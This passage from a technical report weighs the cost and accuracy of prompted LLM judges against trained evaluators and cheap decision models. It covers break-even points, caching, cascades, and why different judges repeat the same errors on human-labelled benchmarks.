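Separate requests cost more only because the team sends the same text four times. The ratio of 1.8 is realistic, since Rao and Callison-Burch measured 1.82 for one of their judges.

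At 1,000 texts a day, the trained evaluator would take about eight months to pay for itself against separate requests. If the team ran every judgment three times to reduce noise, prompting would cost $0.027 per text and the break-even point would fall to about 75,000 texts.

### Falling prices

The price of a given level of language model performance has been falling fast, so the break-even point keeps changing. If the price of prompting fell 13-fold and nothing else changed, separate requests would cost about $0.0007 per text, and the break-even point would rise from 235,000 to about 10.4 million texts. A joint request would cost $0.0004, less than the trained evaluator's running cost, so training would never pay for itself.

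That calculation underestimates the case for training, because trained models also get cheaper to run. If both running costs fell 13-fold, the break-even point would be about 3.1 million texts. It still rises because the saving per text shrinks while the fixed cost stays the same. Part of the fixed cost may also fall, since developers often pay to have a language model generate their training labels, but human labour won't get cheaper at that rate.

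The 13-fold drop is an assumption, and estimates of the actual decline vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of about 3-fold a year for a hard mathematics competition and about 25-fold for an easier set of problems, and a range of 10-fold to 1,000-fold for token prices at a fixed level of performance. A team usually gets these savings only by moving to a newer model, and has to spend part of them on checking the new judge. Even so, an evaluator that needs three years to pay for itself is a poor investment.

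### What prompted judges cost in practice

In one test of *Autorubric*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash graded long research reports by three AI systems against 931 yes-or-no criteria, with a separate request for each criterion. The 5,586 judgments cost $130.06. Claude's cost $111.58, or 4 cents each, and Gemini's cost $18.48, or 0.7 cents each. Claude cost 5.7 to 6.3 times as much as Gemini, depending on which system's reports were graded.

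Both judges ranked the three systems in the same order, but Gemini scored each one 0.04 to 0.15 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Only Claude's scores showed a statistically significant gap between the top two systems. The cheaper judge was therefore good enough for a rough ranking. Nobody checked independently which judge's scores were closer to the truth.

The length of the texts affected the cost almost as much as the choice of judge. The system that wrote the longest reports cost about five times as much to grade as the one that wrote the shortest.

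*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung et al., 2025) measured how much language-model judges gain from reasoning before they answer. Experts in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting had marked whether AI-written reports met specific criteria, and the study tested dozens of judges against about half of these 7,347 verdicts. The scores below are macro-F1 minus a penalty for treating some models' reports more generously than others'.

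| Judge | Output | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Verdict only | 73.4 | $1.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Reasoning, then verdict | 78.1 | $7.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Verdict only | 70.2 | $20.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning, then verdict | 70.9 | $62.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning, then verdict | 78.2 | $41.46 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Reasoning, then verdict | 78.2 | $0.70 |

Reasoning improved Gemini 2.5 Flash by almost 5 points for an extra $6, but it improved Claude by less than a point for an extra $43. Wang and colleagues say that judges without reasoning are two to three orders of magnitude cheaper and faster. But by their own figures, each of these two models costs only 3 to 4 times as much with reasoning as without it, because the judge reads about 1,800 tokens of input either way.

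OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b was the best value, matching Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for under 2% of the cost. That score is slightly inflated because the same data was used to decide which criteria needed more reasoning. With low reasoning effort on every criterion, the model scored 76.7 for $0.50. A team that compared a trained evaluator only with an expensive commercial judge would overestimate how much money training saves.

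### Caching

The ProfBench costs leave out caching discounts. When several requests begin with the same text, the provider can store its calculations for that part and charge less for reusing them. Wang and colleagues note that this can cut the bill to as little as a tenth for judges whose cost comes mostly from input.

Storing input in the cache can cost extra. *Our Own Jev* (Weng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports rates of $2.00 per million tokens for ordinary input, $2.50 for storing it in the cache and $0.20 for reading it back. If the same ratios apply to the four separate requests in the example, and 1,300 of each request's 1,500 input tokens are the same, the first request costs slightly more than before and the other three cost much less. The total falls from $0.009 to about $0.0058 per text, close to the $0.005 for a joint request.

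The caching discount covers only the opening that prompts share, so the text has to come first and the criterion last. Savings also vary from run to run. *Autorubric* reports that grading chemistry answers cost $0.84 with ten worked examples in the prompt and $0.92 with five, because the cache happened to work better in the run with the longer prompt.

### Which improvements to a prompt repay their cost

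Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested inexpensive ways to improve a prompted judge on RewardBench 2, a benchmark with four answers to each question. The judge scores every answer from 1 to 10 and is right only if the best answer alone gets the highest score. One improvement was to add a sentence about what matters for that type of question, such as whether the mathematical reasoning is valid. Another was to sample eight scores and average them.

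| Judge | Method | Accuracy | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | One score | 71.7% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | One score, added sentence | 74.7% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | Eight scores | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | Eight scores, added sentence | 83.6% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Eight scores, added sentence | 81.5% | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Eight scores, added sentence | 85.8% | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | Eight scores | 71.4% | 0.4 |

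The added sentence costs almost nothing. Eight scores cost five times as much as one if, as Lail and Markham assumed, the provider returns all eight replies to a single request and charges for the input once. Three scores gave about 70% of the benefit and, on the same assumption, would cost about 2.1 times as much as one.

The best use of a larger budget was running a small model eight times. Claude Haiku 4.5 with both improvements cost 1.3 times as much as one GPT-5.4 score and was 14 points more accurate. Two other ideas were not worth their cost. Showing the judge an answer that already had a score added almost nothing once the team averaged eight scores. Making extra calls to a large model for answers with unstable scores reached 74.9% at 1.6 times the baseline cost, while GPT-5.4 mini with eight scores reached 79.2% at 1.2 times.

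Part of the benefit of averaging comes from the scoring rule, which counts every tie as an error. Single scores from GPT-5.4 tied on 20.4% of questions, and averaging eight scores reduced this to 4.5%. A team that needs pass-or-fail verdicts would probably gain less from averaging. Lail and Markham also switched off the models' reasoning, which might have provided some of the same benefit, and they didn't test any fine-tuned evaluators.

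### Searching for a good prompt

Prompting can have a fixed cost too. *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* (Salinas, Swelam and Hutter, 2025) searched 4,480 combinations of seven open-weight models, 80 prompts, four temperatures, and whether the judge saw the two answers in one order or both. The usual test has a judge rank a large set of chatbots and compares the result with a human ranking. The paper estimates that testing every combination this way would have cost about $2 million.

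They spent about $2,000 instead, by measuring agreement with individual human preferences and dropping weak combinations early. All 4,480 judged 400 pairs of answers, the best 1,200 judged 1,200 pairs, and the best 400 judged 3,548. Salinas and colleagues then compared the winners with two fine-tuned judges from 2023 on new pairs from the same source:

| Judge | Agreement with people | Cost per 1,000 judgments |
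|---|---|---|
| PandaLM, fine-tuned (7 billion parameters) | 38% | $6.00 |
| JudgeLM, fine-tuned (7 billion) | 42% | $8.60 |
| Best prompted model under 10 billion | 45% | $0.21 |
| Best prompted model of about 70 billion | 49% | $0.48 |
| GPT-4o mini with an existing prompt | 50% | $1.20 |
| *Always choosing the longer answer* | 42% | – |

The prompted models also did better on PandaLM's own test, where the small prompted model scored 67% and PandaLM scored 62%. But the prompted models were newer than the models behind the fine-tuned judges, so these results don't show that training harms a judge. GPT-4o mini did as well as the best fine-tuned model without any search, which suggests that a team with few texts should try an existing prompt first.

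Asking the judge to explain its judgment or write its own answer first lowered its agreement with people, so the cheaper prompts also worked better. This may not hold for models trained to reason, given Gemini 2.5 Flash's gain on ProfBench.

### What it costs to train an evaluator

For *JudgeLM*, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) spent about $4,000 on 100,000 training judgments from GPT-4, or 4 cents each. They trained models of three sizes on different amounts of this data and measured agreement with GPT-4:

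| Training judgments | Approximate cost of labels | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 33 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,500 | $140 | 75.9% | 80.6% | 85.4% |
| 10,000 | $400 | 78.9% | 83.2% | 87.5% |
| 30,000 | $1,200 | 81.4% | 84.4% | 88.8% |
| 100,000 | $4,000 | 83.7% | 85.9% | 90.1% |

The largest model trained on $140 of labels agreed with GPT-4 more often than the smallest one trained on $4,000 of labels. It took 15 minutes to judge 5,000 pairs on a machine with eight GPUs, compared with 3 minutes for the smallest. At $1.25 per GPU-hour, the difference is $0.0004 per pair. A team would have to judge almost 10 million pairs before the smaller model's lower running cost made up for its extra $3,860 of labels, so for most teams a larger base model is a better investment than more data.

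Computing time for training can cost very little. Weng and colleagues at PayPal trained two evaluators to sort records of AI-assisted coding sessions before using the records as training data. The evaluators classified each session on three questions, including whether it involved coding. This task doesn't require judging quality, but the method is the same as for decision models. The team fine-tuned models with 4 and 27 billion parameters on 1,818 labelled records.

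| | Frontier model, prompted | Trained, 4 billion | Trained, 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | – | 42 minutes on one GPU | 90 minutes on three GPUs |
| Training cost at $1.25 per GPU-hour | – | $0.87 | $5.59 |
| Cost per 1,000 sessions | $6.30 | $0.06 | $0.62 |
| Agreement with frontier model: coding or not | – | 85% | 83% |
| Agreement with frontier model: which of eight domains | – | 68% | 69.5% |

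The trained evaluators were 10 to 100 times cheaper to run than the frontier model, but they assigned almost a third of the sessions to a different domain than it did. They agreed with it slightly less often on test sessions that did not overlap with the training data.

Judging all 148,000 records once with the smaller evaluator saves about $920, which would pay for only a few days of an engineer's time. The project still made sense for PayPal because the collection grows daily, the company wants to judge it again whenever the categories change, and the records contain source code that can't leave the company.

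### Why trained evaluators are cheap to run

Much of the saving comes from leaving out the reasons for each score. JudgeLM gives its scores first and its reasons afterwards, so users can stop it once it has given the scores. On the eight-GPU machine, the smallest version judged 5,000 pairs in 3 minutes without reasons and 50 minutes with them. At $1.25 per GPU-hour, 1,000 pairs cost $0.10 without reasons and $1.67 with them. Both figures are far below the $8.60 in Salinas and colleagues' comparison, probably because the two teams ran the model on different hardware and software.

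On a single consumer graphics card, the 8-billion-parameter evaluator in *FairJudge* (2026) judged 1,000 samples in 79 seconds when it gave only verdicts, and in almost 17 minutes when it wrote out its reasoning.

A team can get this saving without training anything, because a prompted open-weight model can also return only a verdict. It costs the same to run as a trained evaluator of the same size, so the trained evaluator saves nothing per text and the team never recovers the cost of training. Training saves money only if it makes a small model accurate enough to replace a larger or slower one.

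### Costs that budgets leave out

Human labour often costs more than computing. *Judging the Judges* (2024), a study of how well language models work as judges, took about 200 GPU-hours, $125 in OpenAI fees and 75 hours of human annotation. At $1.25 per GPU-hour and an illustrative wage of $30 an hour, the GPUs would cost $250 and the annotation $2,250. About a third of those hours went into the published experiments, and the rest went into trials, which are easy to leave out of a budget.

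Specialist labels cost far more. The ProfBench experts spent 10 to 20 hours on each of 80 tasks, or 800 to 1,600 hours in total, writing the task and its criteria and marking three answers. By comparison, running the chosen judge on the benchmark costs $0.70.

Both strategies need human labels for validation, so the first set of labels has little effect on the break-even point. Later sets can have a larger effect, because a team that uses prompts has to validate again when it changes models, while a team with a trained evaluator has to do so when its texts change.

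Retraining may also require new labels, as a test on chemistry exams shows. The dataset's creators fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small model, on about 250 graded student answers to each of four questions. *Autorubric* reports that it judged 86.8% of criteria correctly on other answers to the same questions, compared with 80.7% for Gemini 3 Flash with five worked examples. When RoBERTa was trained on three questions and tested on the fourth, its accuracy was only 61% to 69%. An examiner using such a model would have to grade a few hundred answers by hand for every new question, while Gemini needs a handful at most.

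Stored labels can also go out of date. Weng and colleagues had two frontier-model judges relabel 500 sessions. Where the two agreed, their label matched the stored one only 27% of the time. Some of the old labels came from smaller models, so drift doesn't explain the whole mismatch, but a team that retrains on old labels may teach its evaluator outdated categories.

Idle hardware can cancel out the savings. PayPal's figure of $0.06 per 1,000 sessions counts only the time the GPU is working. A GPU rented around the clock at $1.25 an hour costs $30 a day. At 1,000 sessions a day, the smaller evaluator would run for three minutes and cost almost five times as much as the frontier model. It becomes cheaper at about 4,800 sessions a day. A team with less to score can collect its texts and rent a GPU for an hour when it needs one, if it can wait for the scores.

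### Using an evaluator that someone else has trained

A team that downloads a public evaluator such as Prometheus 2 pays nothing for training data or training. If setup costs $200 and the other figures in the example stay the same, the team breaks even after about 24,000 texts compared with using separate requests, or about 44,000 compared with using a joint request. The team still has to test the evaluator on its own texts. It may also have to write reference answers, which some evaluators need to score accurately. Writing them could easily cost more than $200.

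Hosted decision models also remove the cost of idle hardware. Perplexity charges $0.02 per million input tokens for Decider, and TypeSafe charges $0.042 for Jev. Neither charges for output. A 2,000-token request costs $0.00004 with Decider or about $0.00008 with Jev, compared with $0.005 for the joint request in the example. Rao and Callison-Burch's LLM judges cost 16 to 357 times as much as these two models.

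At these prices, a team may not save money by running its own evaluator. Decider and PayPal's larger evaluator both have 27 billion parameters, but Perplexity charges $0.04 for 1,000 Decider requests of 2,000 tokens each, while 1,000 sessions on PayPal's hardware cost $0.62. PayPal's system handled one request at a time, whereas a provider can keep its hardware busy with requests from many customers. Decider's weights are public, so a team can use the hosted version for routine scoring and keep a copy of the weights in case Perplexity raises the price or withdraws the service.

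## Do the two make different mistakes, and does combining them help?

A decision model costs so little that a team could run it on every text, keep its confident verdicts, and pay for a better, more expensive evaluator to judge the rest again. This arrangement, called a cascade, usually saves money. Its effect on accuracy depends on whether the two evaluators make different mistakes.

### When a cascade beats its better judge

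Suppose a cheap evaluator is right on 75 of 100 texts and an expensive one is right on 78. The team keeps the cheap evaluator's 60 most confident verdicts and sends the other 40 texts to the expensive one.

| | Both right | Only the cheap one right | Only the expensive one right | Both wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 50 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 60 |
| Passed on | 15 | 6 | 11 | 8 | 40 |
| All texts | 65 | 10 | 13 | 12 | 100 |

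The cascade gets 50 + 4 = 54 of the kept texts right and 15 + 11 = 26 of the others. That makes 80, two more than the expensive evaluator gets alone. Those two come entirely from the kept texts, where the cheap evaluator alone is right on four and the expensive one alone is right on two. The 11 texts that the expensive evaluator rescues lift the cascade above the cheap evaluator, but the expensive one would have got them right anyway. In general,

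gain over the expensive evaluator = share kept × (cheap one's accuracy on kept texts − expensive one's accuracy on kept texts)

Here that is 0.6 × (90.0% − 86.7%) = 2 points.

If the two evaluators were right and wrong on exactly the same kept texts, combining them would not improve accuracy. The cascade would still be as accurate as the expensive evaluator alone, while sending it only 40% of the texts.

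The cheap evaluator must also be able to identify the texts it is likely to misjudge. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of decision models, warns that a first evaluator near chance level passes 90% to 100% of the texts to the second, which eliminates the saving.

### Sending half the cases to GPT-4

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* found that trained judges did poorly outside their training data and proposed a cascade, CascadedEval, to compensate. A trained judge evaluates every case, and GPT-4 re-evaluates the half where the judge is least confident.

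The method takes confidence from the probabilities the judge gave to every possible token while it wrote its evaluation. The printed formula is

SE = −(1/T) × Σ p × ln p

where T is the number of tokens written and the sum covers every possible token at every position. This is the average entropy, which rises with uncertainty. If a judge writes only "A" or "B", probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give an entropy of 0.33, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.69. But Huang and colleagues treat a high score as a sign of confidence, and their judges were more accurate on the half of the cases with higher scores. The experiments therefore probably used the formula without the minus sign. A team that copied it as printed would keep the doubtful verdicts and send the confident ones to GPT-4.

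A second step subtracts the base model's score from the trained judge's, to isolate the confidence that training added. With the sign corrected, this measures how much training reduced the entropy. Suppose the trained judge has an entropy of 0.33 on each of two cases, and the base model has 0.60 on the first and 0.35 on the second. The first case gets the higher confidence score (0.27 against 0.02), because it is more likely to resemble the training data. The subtraction made little difference to the results. On the more confident half of the cases, JudgeLM's accuracy averaged 79.1% with it and 79.6% without it, compared with 68.4% on a random half.

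These are the results when GPT-4 re-evaluated half the cases:

| Judge | SALAD-Bench | JudgeLM test | PandaLM test | Auto-J test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM alone | 82.8% | 82.4% | 68.2% | 45.3% | 69.7% |
| JudgeLM, then GPT-4 | 96.4% | 84.5% | 75.1% | 54.1% | 77.5% |
| Auto-J alone | 72.8% | 77.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 69.1% |
| Auto-J, then GPT-4 | 93.9% | 81.1% | 76.3% | 57.7% | 77.2% |
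| GPT-4 alone | 98.8% | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% | 78.9% |

Sending a random half to GPT-4 would have given JudgeLM an average of about 74.3%, so choosing the cases by confidence added about 3 points. The cascade scored higher than GPT-4 alone in three of the eight comparisons, each time by less than a point. On average it lost 1 to 2 points and halved the GPT-4 bill, though the correction adds the cost of running the base model.

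### Two decision models against three prompted judges

GPT-4 and the judges of 2023 are now old. The most recent direct comparison is Rao and Callison-Burch's September 2026 study, which they extended in October to include a second decision model. They tested the two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, against three fast, low-priced general models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

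All five judges evaluated the same 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion, drawn from seven benchmarks with human labels and divided into nine panels. Two panels used yes-or-no criteria, and the other seven mostly used scales of three to five levels. Every judge received the same criterion texts, which the researchers fixed in advance and did not tune for any model. In the main runs, the prompted judges received one criterion per request.

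The figures below show the percentage of verdicts that exactly matched the human label. If several people rated a text, the label is their average, rounded to the nearest level. The last column shows how often one human rater matched the rounded average of the others.

| Panel | Jev | Decider | Luna | Gemini | DeepSeek | Human rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry answers (yes or no) | 81.0 | 80.3 | 77.8 | 76.1 | 79.2 | – |
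| Health chatbot replies (yes or no) | 77.1 | 75.4 | 70.4 | 79.6 | 76.4 | – |
| Learner essays | 13.4 | 47.1 | 14.1 | 29.8 | 15.0 | 51.4 |
| Single chatbot turns | 56.2 | 50.1 | 57.7 | 60.6 | 59.5 | 63.8 |
| Whole chatbot dialogues | 48.6 | 41.1 | 46.7 | 56.9 | 46.9 | 64.9 |
| Assistant replies (HelpSteer2) | 48.6 | 63.1 | 39.2 | 54.6 | 46.8 | – |
| Answers to everyday questions | 68.7 | 69.5 | 71.6 | 67.4 | 65.0 | 55.4 |
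| Replies about a given fact | 62.0 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 65.6 | 58.8 | 61.7 |
| Replies in a given persona | 56.4 | 57.8 | 60.6 | 60.6 | 57.8 | 72.6 |

Each decision model was compared with three prompted judges on nine panels, making 27 comparisons per model. Jev was significantly ahead in four and significantly behind in four. Three of its four leads were on the yes-or-no panels, and all four deficits were on the scales. The Decider was ahead in eight and behind in five. When the prompted judges read the whole rubric at once, Jev was behind in three comparisons and the Decider in six.

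A comparison without a significant difference doesn't show that two judges are equally good. Eleven of Jev's 27 comparisons were inconclusive, and the panel of whole dialogues had only 25 texts.

Similar accuracy can also mean that all the judges are poor. On the HelpSteer2 replies, a rule that always gave each criterion's most common level was right 60.0% of the time, more than any judge except the Decider. On the everyday questions, a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer got 68.1%, and no judge's accuracy differed significantly from that.

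The cost differences are much clearer. Judging all nine panels cost $0.06 with either decision model, $1.84 with Luna, $4.18 with DeepSeek and $20.59 with Gemini. It took Jev 29 seconds and the Decider 149, while the prompted judges took between 14 minutes and an hour and three quarters. Across both ways of presenting the criteria, the prompted judges cost 16 to 357 times as much. (The upper figure would be 325 if Perplexity charged the higher launch price that still appears in its changelog, since the multiples for the Decider would halve.)

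The comparison has some important limits:

- The Decider's training data included HelpSteer2's human labels, so its best margins over the prompted judges on that panel may reflect familiarity with the rating scheme. The published list of data doesn't show whether it had seen the same replies.
- TypeSafe hasn't disclosed Jev's training data.
- The prompts contained no graded examples, which might have helped the prompted judges.
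- Rao and Callison-Burch tried a higher-priced model from each vendor, but no flagship such as GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The prompted judges repeat the decision models' errors

Only the prompted judges reason before they answer, so the two kinds of judge might make mistakes on different texts. To test this, Rao and Callison-Burch took each decision model's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven panels with scales. For each model, this gave 84 errors and 252 verdicts on the same pairs from the three prompted judges.

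Some of those verdicts would repeat the error by chance. If Luna rates half of all "somewhat deep" dialogues as shallow, it will repeat about half of Jev's errors of that kind even if the two judges' errors are independent. The researchers therefore calculated how often each judge gave that wrong answer on other texts with the same criterion and human label.

| | Verdicts that repeated the error | Expected if errors were independent |
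|---|---|---|
| Jev's confident errors | 242 of 252 (96.0%) | 50.3% |
| The Decider's confident errors | 218 of 252 (86.5%) | 47.9% |

The baseline accounts for the criterion and the label, but not for the individual text. A text that misleads any reader who has only the criterion to go on will mislead all the judges. That could explain why the judges make the same errors, but these errors are still as much of a problem for a cascade.

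When Jev was wrong, the prompted judges gave the same wrong answer 58% to 68% of the time, depending on the panel. The share was highest, at 81% to 93%, among the errors Jev was most confident about, which are the ones a cascade keeps.

### What the cascades gained

Rao and Callison-Burch used the recorded verdicts to work out how cascades would have performed. The best result in the main runs came from the health chatbot replies, with Jev first and Gemini second:

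| | Pairs | Only Jev right | Only Gemini right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 270 | 18 | 10 |
| Passed on | 136 | 15 | 32 |

The gain over Gemini is (18 − 10) / 406, or 2.0 points, at about a third of Gemini's cost. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18).

In one cascade on the HelpSteer2 replies, Jev judged 301 pairs itself and passed the other 51 to Gemini. Of those 51, only Gemini was right on 16 and only Jev on one. These corrections don't count as a gain over using Gemini for every pair, because Gemini would have judged them anyway. On the 301 pairs Jev kept, only Jev was right on 27 and only Gemini on 32, so the cascade scored 52.8%, below Gemini's 54.3%.

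No cascade with a low-priced judge as its second stage beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points. That figure is optimistic because the researchers chose the confidence threshold on the same texts they used to measure the gain. When they chose thresholds on separate texts, the maximum was 2.5 points. No cascade with a higher-priced model beat the best single judge of either price level by more than 1.7 points.

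The reason differed between the two decision models. There were few kept texts that Jev got right and the prompted judges got wrong. The Decider was already the best single judge on six of the nine panels for at least one way of asking the question, so adding a weaker judge could improve little on its results.

Combining the three prompted judges by vote didn't help either. Their median verdict was never significantly more accurate than the best single judge's, and it matched Jev's wrong answer on 82 of Jev's 84 confident errors.

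Cascades saved money. A Jev-first cascade tuned to match the best prompted judge, with thresholds chosen on separate texts, cost less than half as much as that judge on seven of the nine panels. It usually lost up to 2 points of accuracy on new texts. When the prompted judges read whole rubrics, which makes them cheaper, the cascade cost less than half as much on only four panels.

### A flagship model as the second judge

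The study's most serious gap is that it did not use a flagship model as the second judge. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) did so in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, pairing Jev with GPT-6 Astra. Most of their tasks had an objectively correct verdict, such as which of two solutions to a problem is right, whereas Rao and Callison-Burch mostly used ratings of quality.

They fixed a confidence threshold in advance and tested the cascade on 1,610 new pairs of responses. Jev passed 31% of them to GPT-6. The cascade was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the price. In another test, on two new sets of tasks where Jev alone was 14 points less accurate than GPT-6, the cascade exactly matched GPT-6's accuracy. But Jev had to pass on 74% of the pairs, so the cascade saved only a quarter of the cost.

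A much stronger second judge therefore corrects many more of Jev's uncertain verdicts, but the cascade is still barely more accurate than that judge alone. This is because both models were right or both were wrong on all but 2 of the 2,332 items where Jev gave its answer a probability of 1.

The saving is smaller when the cascade is compared with other flagship models. In the same tests, GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly more accurate than GPT-6 at half the price, so a team could get most of the saving by switching to Sol. A cascade with Sol as its second judge might be cheaper still, but Li and colleagues used GPT-6 in their main cascade.

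Their results also show which tasks suit a cascade. Jev was about as accurate as GPT-6 on tasks that can be judged by reading the text, such as assessing the quality of a chat reply or checking whether a supplied source supports an answer. It was 13 points less accurate on code, 14 on maths and 28 on logic puzzles, where a judge has to work out the answer.

Jev's confidence was a good indicator of most of these errors, but not when the worse answer was more elaborately written. In those pairs, 7.9% of its confident verdicts were wrong, compared with 1.5% when the better answer was more elaborate. A cascade that accepts Jev's confident verdicts would keep these errors.

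The threshold also has to suit the team's own texts. Picking the threshold that looked best on about 100 labelled examples carried a 45% risk of losing more than 2 points. Li and colleagues cut that risk to about 5% by using a cautious lower estimate of the cascade's accuracy instead.

### The exception: learner essays

The learner essays are the only panel where a decision model clearly differed from the prompted judges. American school pupils learning English wrote the essays, and two trained raters scored each one from 1 to 5 on six traits, including grammar and vocabulary. The Decider matched the human label 47.1% of the time when it treated the levels as separate options and 51.0% when it treated them as a scale, almost the same as one human rater (51.4%). Gemini matched it 29.8% of the time, and the other prompted judges and Jev about 14%.

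The others were mainly too strict. On the essays, 99.5% of Jev's errors were scores below the human label. Levels 4 and 5 made up 36% of the human labels, but no more than about 4% of the verdicts from Jev or any prompted judge. When Rao and Callison-Burch added one level to every score, accuracy rose to between 47% and 60% for Jev and the prompted judges, and Gemini became more accurate than the human rater. Jev ranked the essays about as well as a human rater did, with a correlation of 0.48 for each.

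The Decider therefore does better on these essays mostly because its scores start at the right level of severity. A team with some human scores could give the other judges much of the same advantage by adjusting their scores to match the human average.

The size of the Decider's remaining error depends on how the labels are rounded. Nearly half the labels were averages that fell halfway between two levels, such as 2.5, and the researchers rounded these up. On average, the Decider was 0.46 levels too strict with halves rounded up, but neither strict nor lenient with halves rounded down.

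Nobody has explained why the Decider did so well. The published list of its training data doesn't name this essay collection, but it doesn't itemise all of the data. A cascade couldn't exploit the difference between the Decider and the prompted judges, because a second judge helps only if it is right where the Decider is wrong. On the Decider's 12 most confident errors here, the prompted judges repeated its answer slightly less often than chance would predict, but all 36 of their verdicts were wrong, and most were even stricter than the Decider's.

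### Why do the judges share errors?

Human raters may have known things that the criteria left out. The essay raters learned in training what to expect from pupils who are still learning English. The judges had only the written criteria, which define level 3 in grammar as "some errors" and level 5 as "native-like facility". A judge that compares the essays with a native speaker's writing will score them too low.

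Jev and the prompted judges scored two sets of chatbot replies using the same definition of "engaging". Their scores were 0.7 to 1.0 levels below the human raters' on the first set, but at most 0.3 levels below on the second. The raters gave the top score much more often in the first set, perhaps because they were comparing its replies with each other.

Some conventions are odd. One criterion was whether a reply made good use of a given fact, but for 18 replies the data contained only the placeholder "_nofact" instead of a fact. Raters passed all 18, and Jev failed 16 of them.

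This explanation fits Jev and the prompted judges better than the Decider, which passed 16 of the 18 replies without a fact. The explanation is also tentative because Rao and Callison-Burch found the supposed conventions by looking at the judges' errors.

**Common training data.** Language models learn from much the same text, and developers often train one model on another's output. For example, the Decider's published training code uses GPT-5.6 Sol, from the same model family as Luna, to label synthetic examples.

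Judges from different companies do share many errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the correlation between judges' errors when they chose the better of two responses. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the judges always fail on the same pairs. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, it averaged 0.56. For ten judges built from five small open-weight models, each with two prompts, it averaged 0.21. With n judges and an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent judges that would provide the same amount of evidence is

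n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

so the ten small judges are worth 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206), or about 3.5. In another test, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were worth 2.2. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, where independent errors would predict fewer than one item in total.

The correlation between large and small models was only 0.07, which favors combining them, but the small models were right only about two thirds of the time. On one benchmark, a vote among all the models got 91.5% right, compared with 93.3% for a vote among the three large ones. On a safety benchmark where the large models were weaker, the mixed group did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

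When Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned three small models to judge, the average correlation between the models' errors fell only slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. But accuracy rose by less than a point, so the training may have been too weak to show what a heavily trained evaluator would do.

**Noisy labels.** If a human label is wrong, every judge that gets the right answer appears to make the same mistake. Li and colleagues had a person recheck 26 cases where both Jev and GPT-6 seemed wrong about invented facts, and in 24 of them the evidence didn't support the benchmark's label. In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, individual ratings exist for 72 of Jev's confident errors, and the raters had disagreed on 62 of those.

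Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of noise by randomly reversing up to 10% of the labels. The correlation between their small judges' errors rose only slightly, from 0.208 to 0.226. This is weak evidence about the large models, because accurate judges make so few real errors that wrong labels can account for many of their apparent ones. For example, if 4% of labels were wrong and several judges each matched 92% of the labels but otherwise erred independently, their apparent errors would still have a correlation of about 0.43.

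Random mistakes in the labels can't explain the judges' errors on the essays, though. They would make the judges look too lenient about as often as too strict, but nearly all the errors went in one direction.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Rao and Callison-Burch suggest giving the same criterion texts to untrained human readers, and giving the judges example essays for each level. They also propose rerunning the panels with the instructions that the original raters received. Adding a fresh round of expert labels would test for noise at the same time. Each explanation predicts a different pattern on the texts where all the judges disagree with the human label:

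| Explanation | New experts with the full instructions | Untrained readers with only the criteria | Judges with the full instructions and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstated conventions | Confirm the old label | Make the judges' errors | Make far fewer errors |
| Common training data | Confirm the old label | Mostly agree with the old label | Still make many of the errors |
| Noisy labels | Often choose the judges' answer | Often choose the judges' answer | Still disagree with the old label |

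The untrained readers are the most useful group for distinguishing the effects of conventions from those of training data, because people who have never seen a model's training data can't have picked up habits from it. Examples are less informative because they might correct a judge's severity whatever its cause. The new experts must not see the old labels or the judges' verdicts, and the sample should include texts where the judges agreed with the label, so that the experts can't guess which labels are in doubt.
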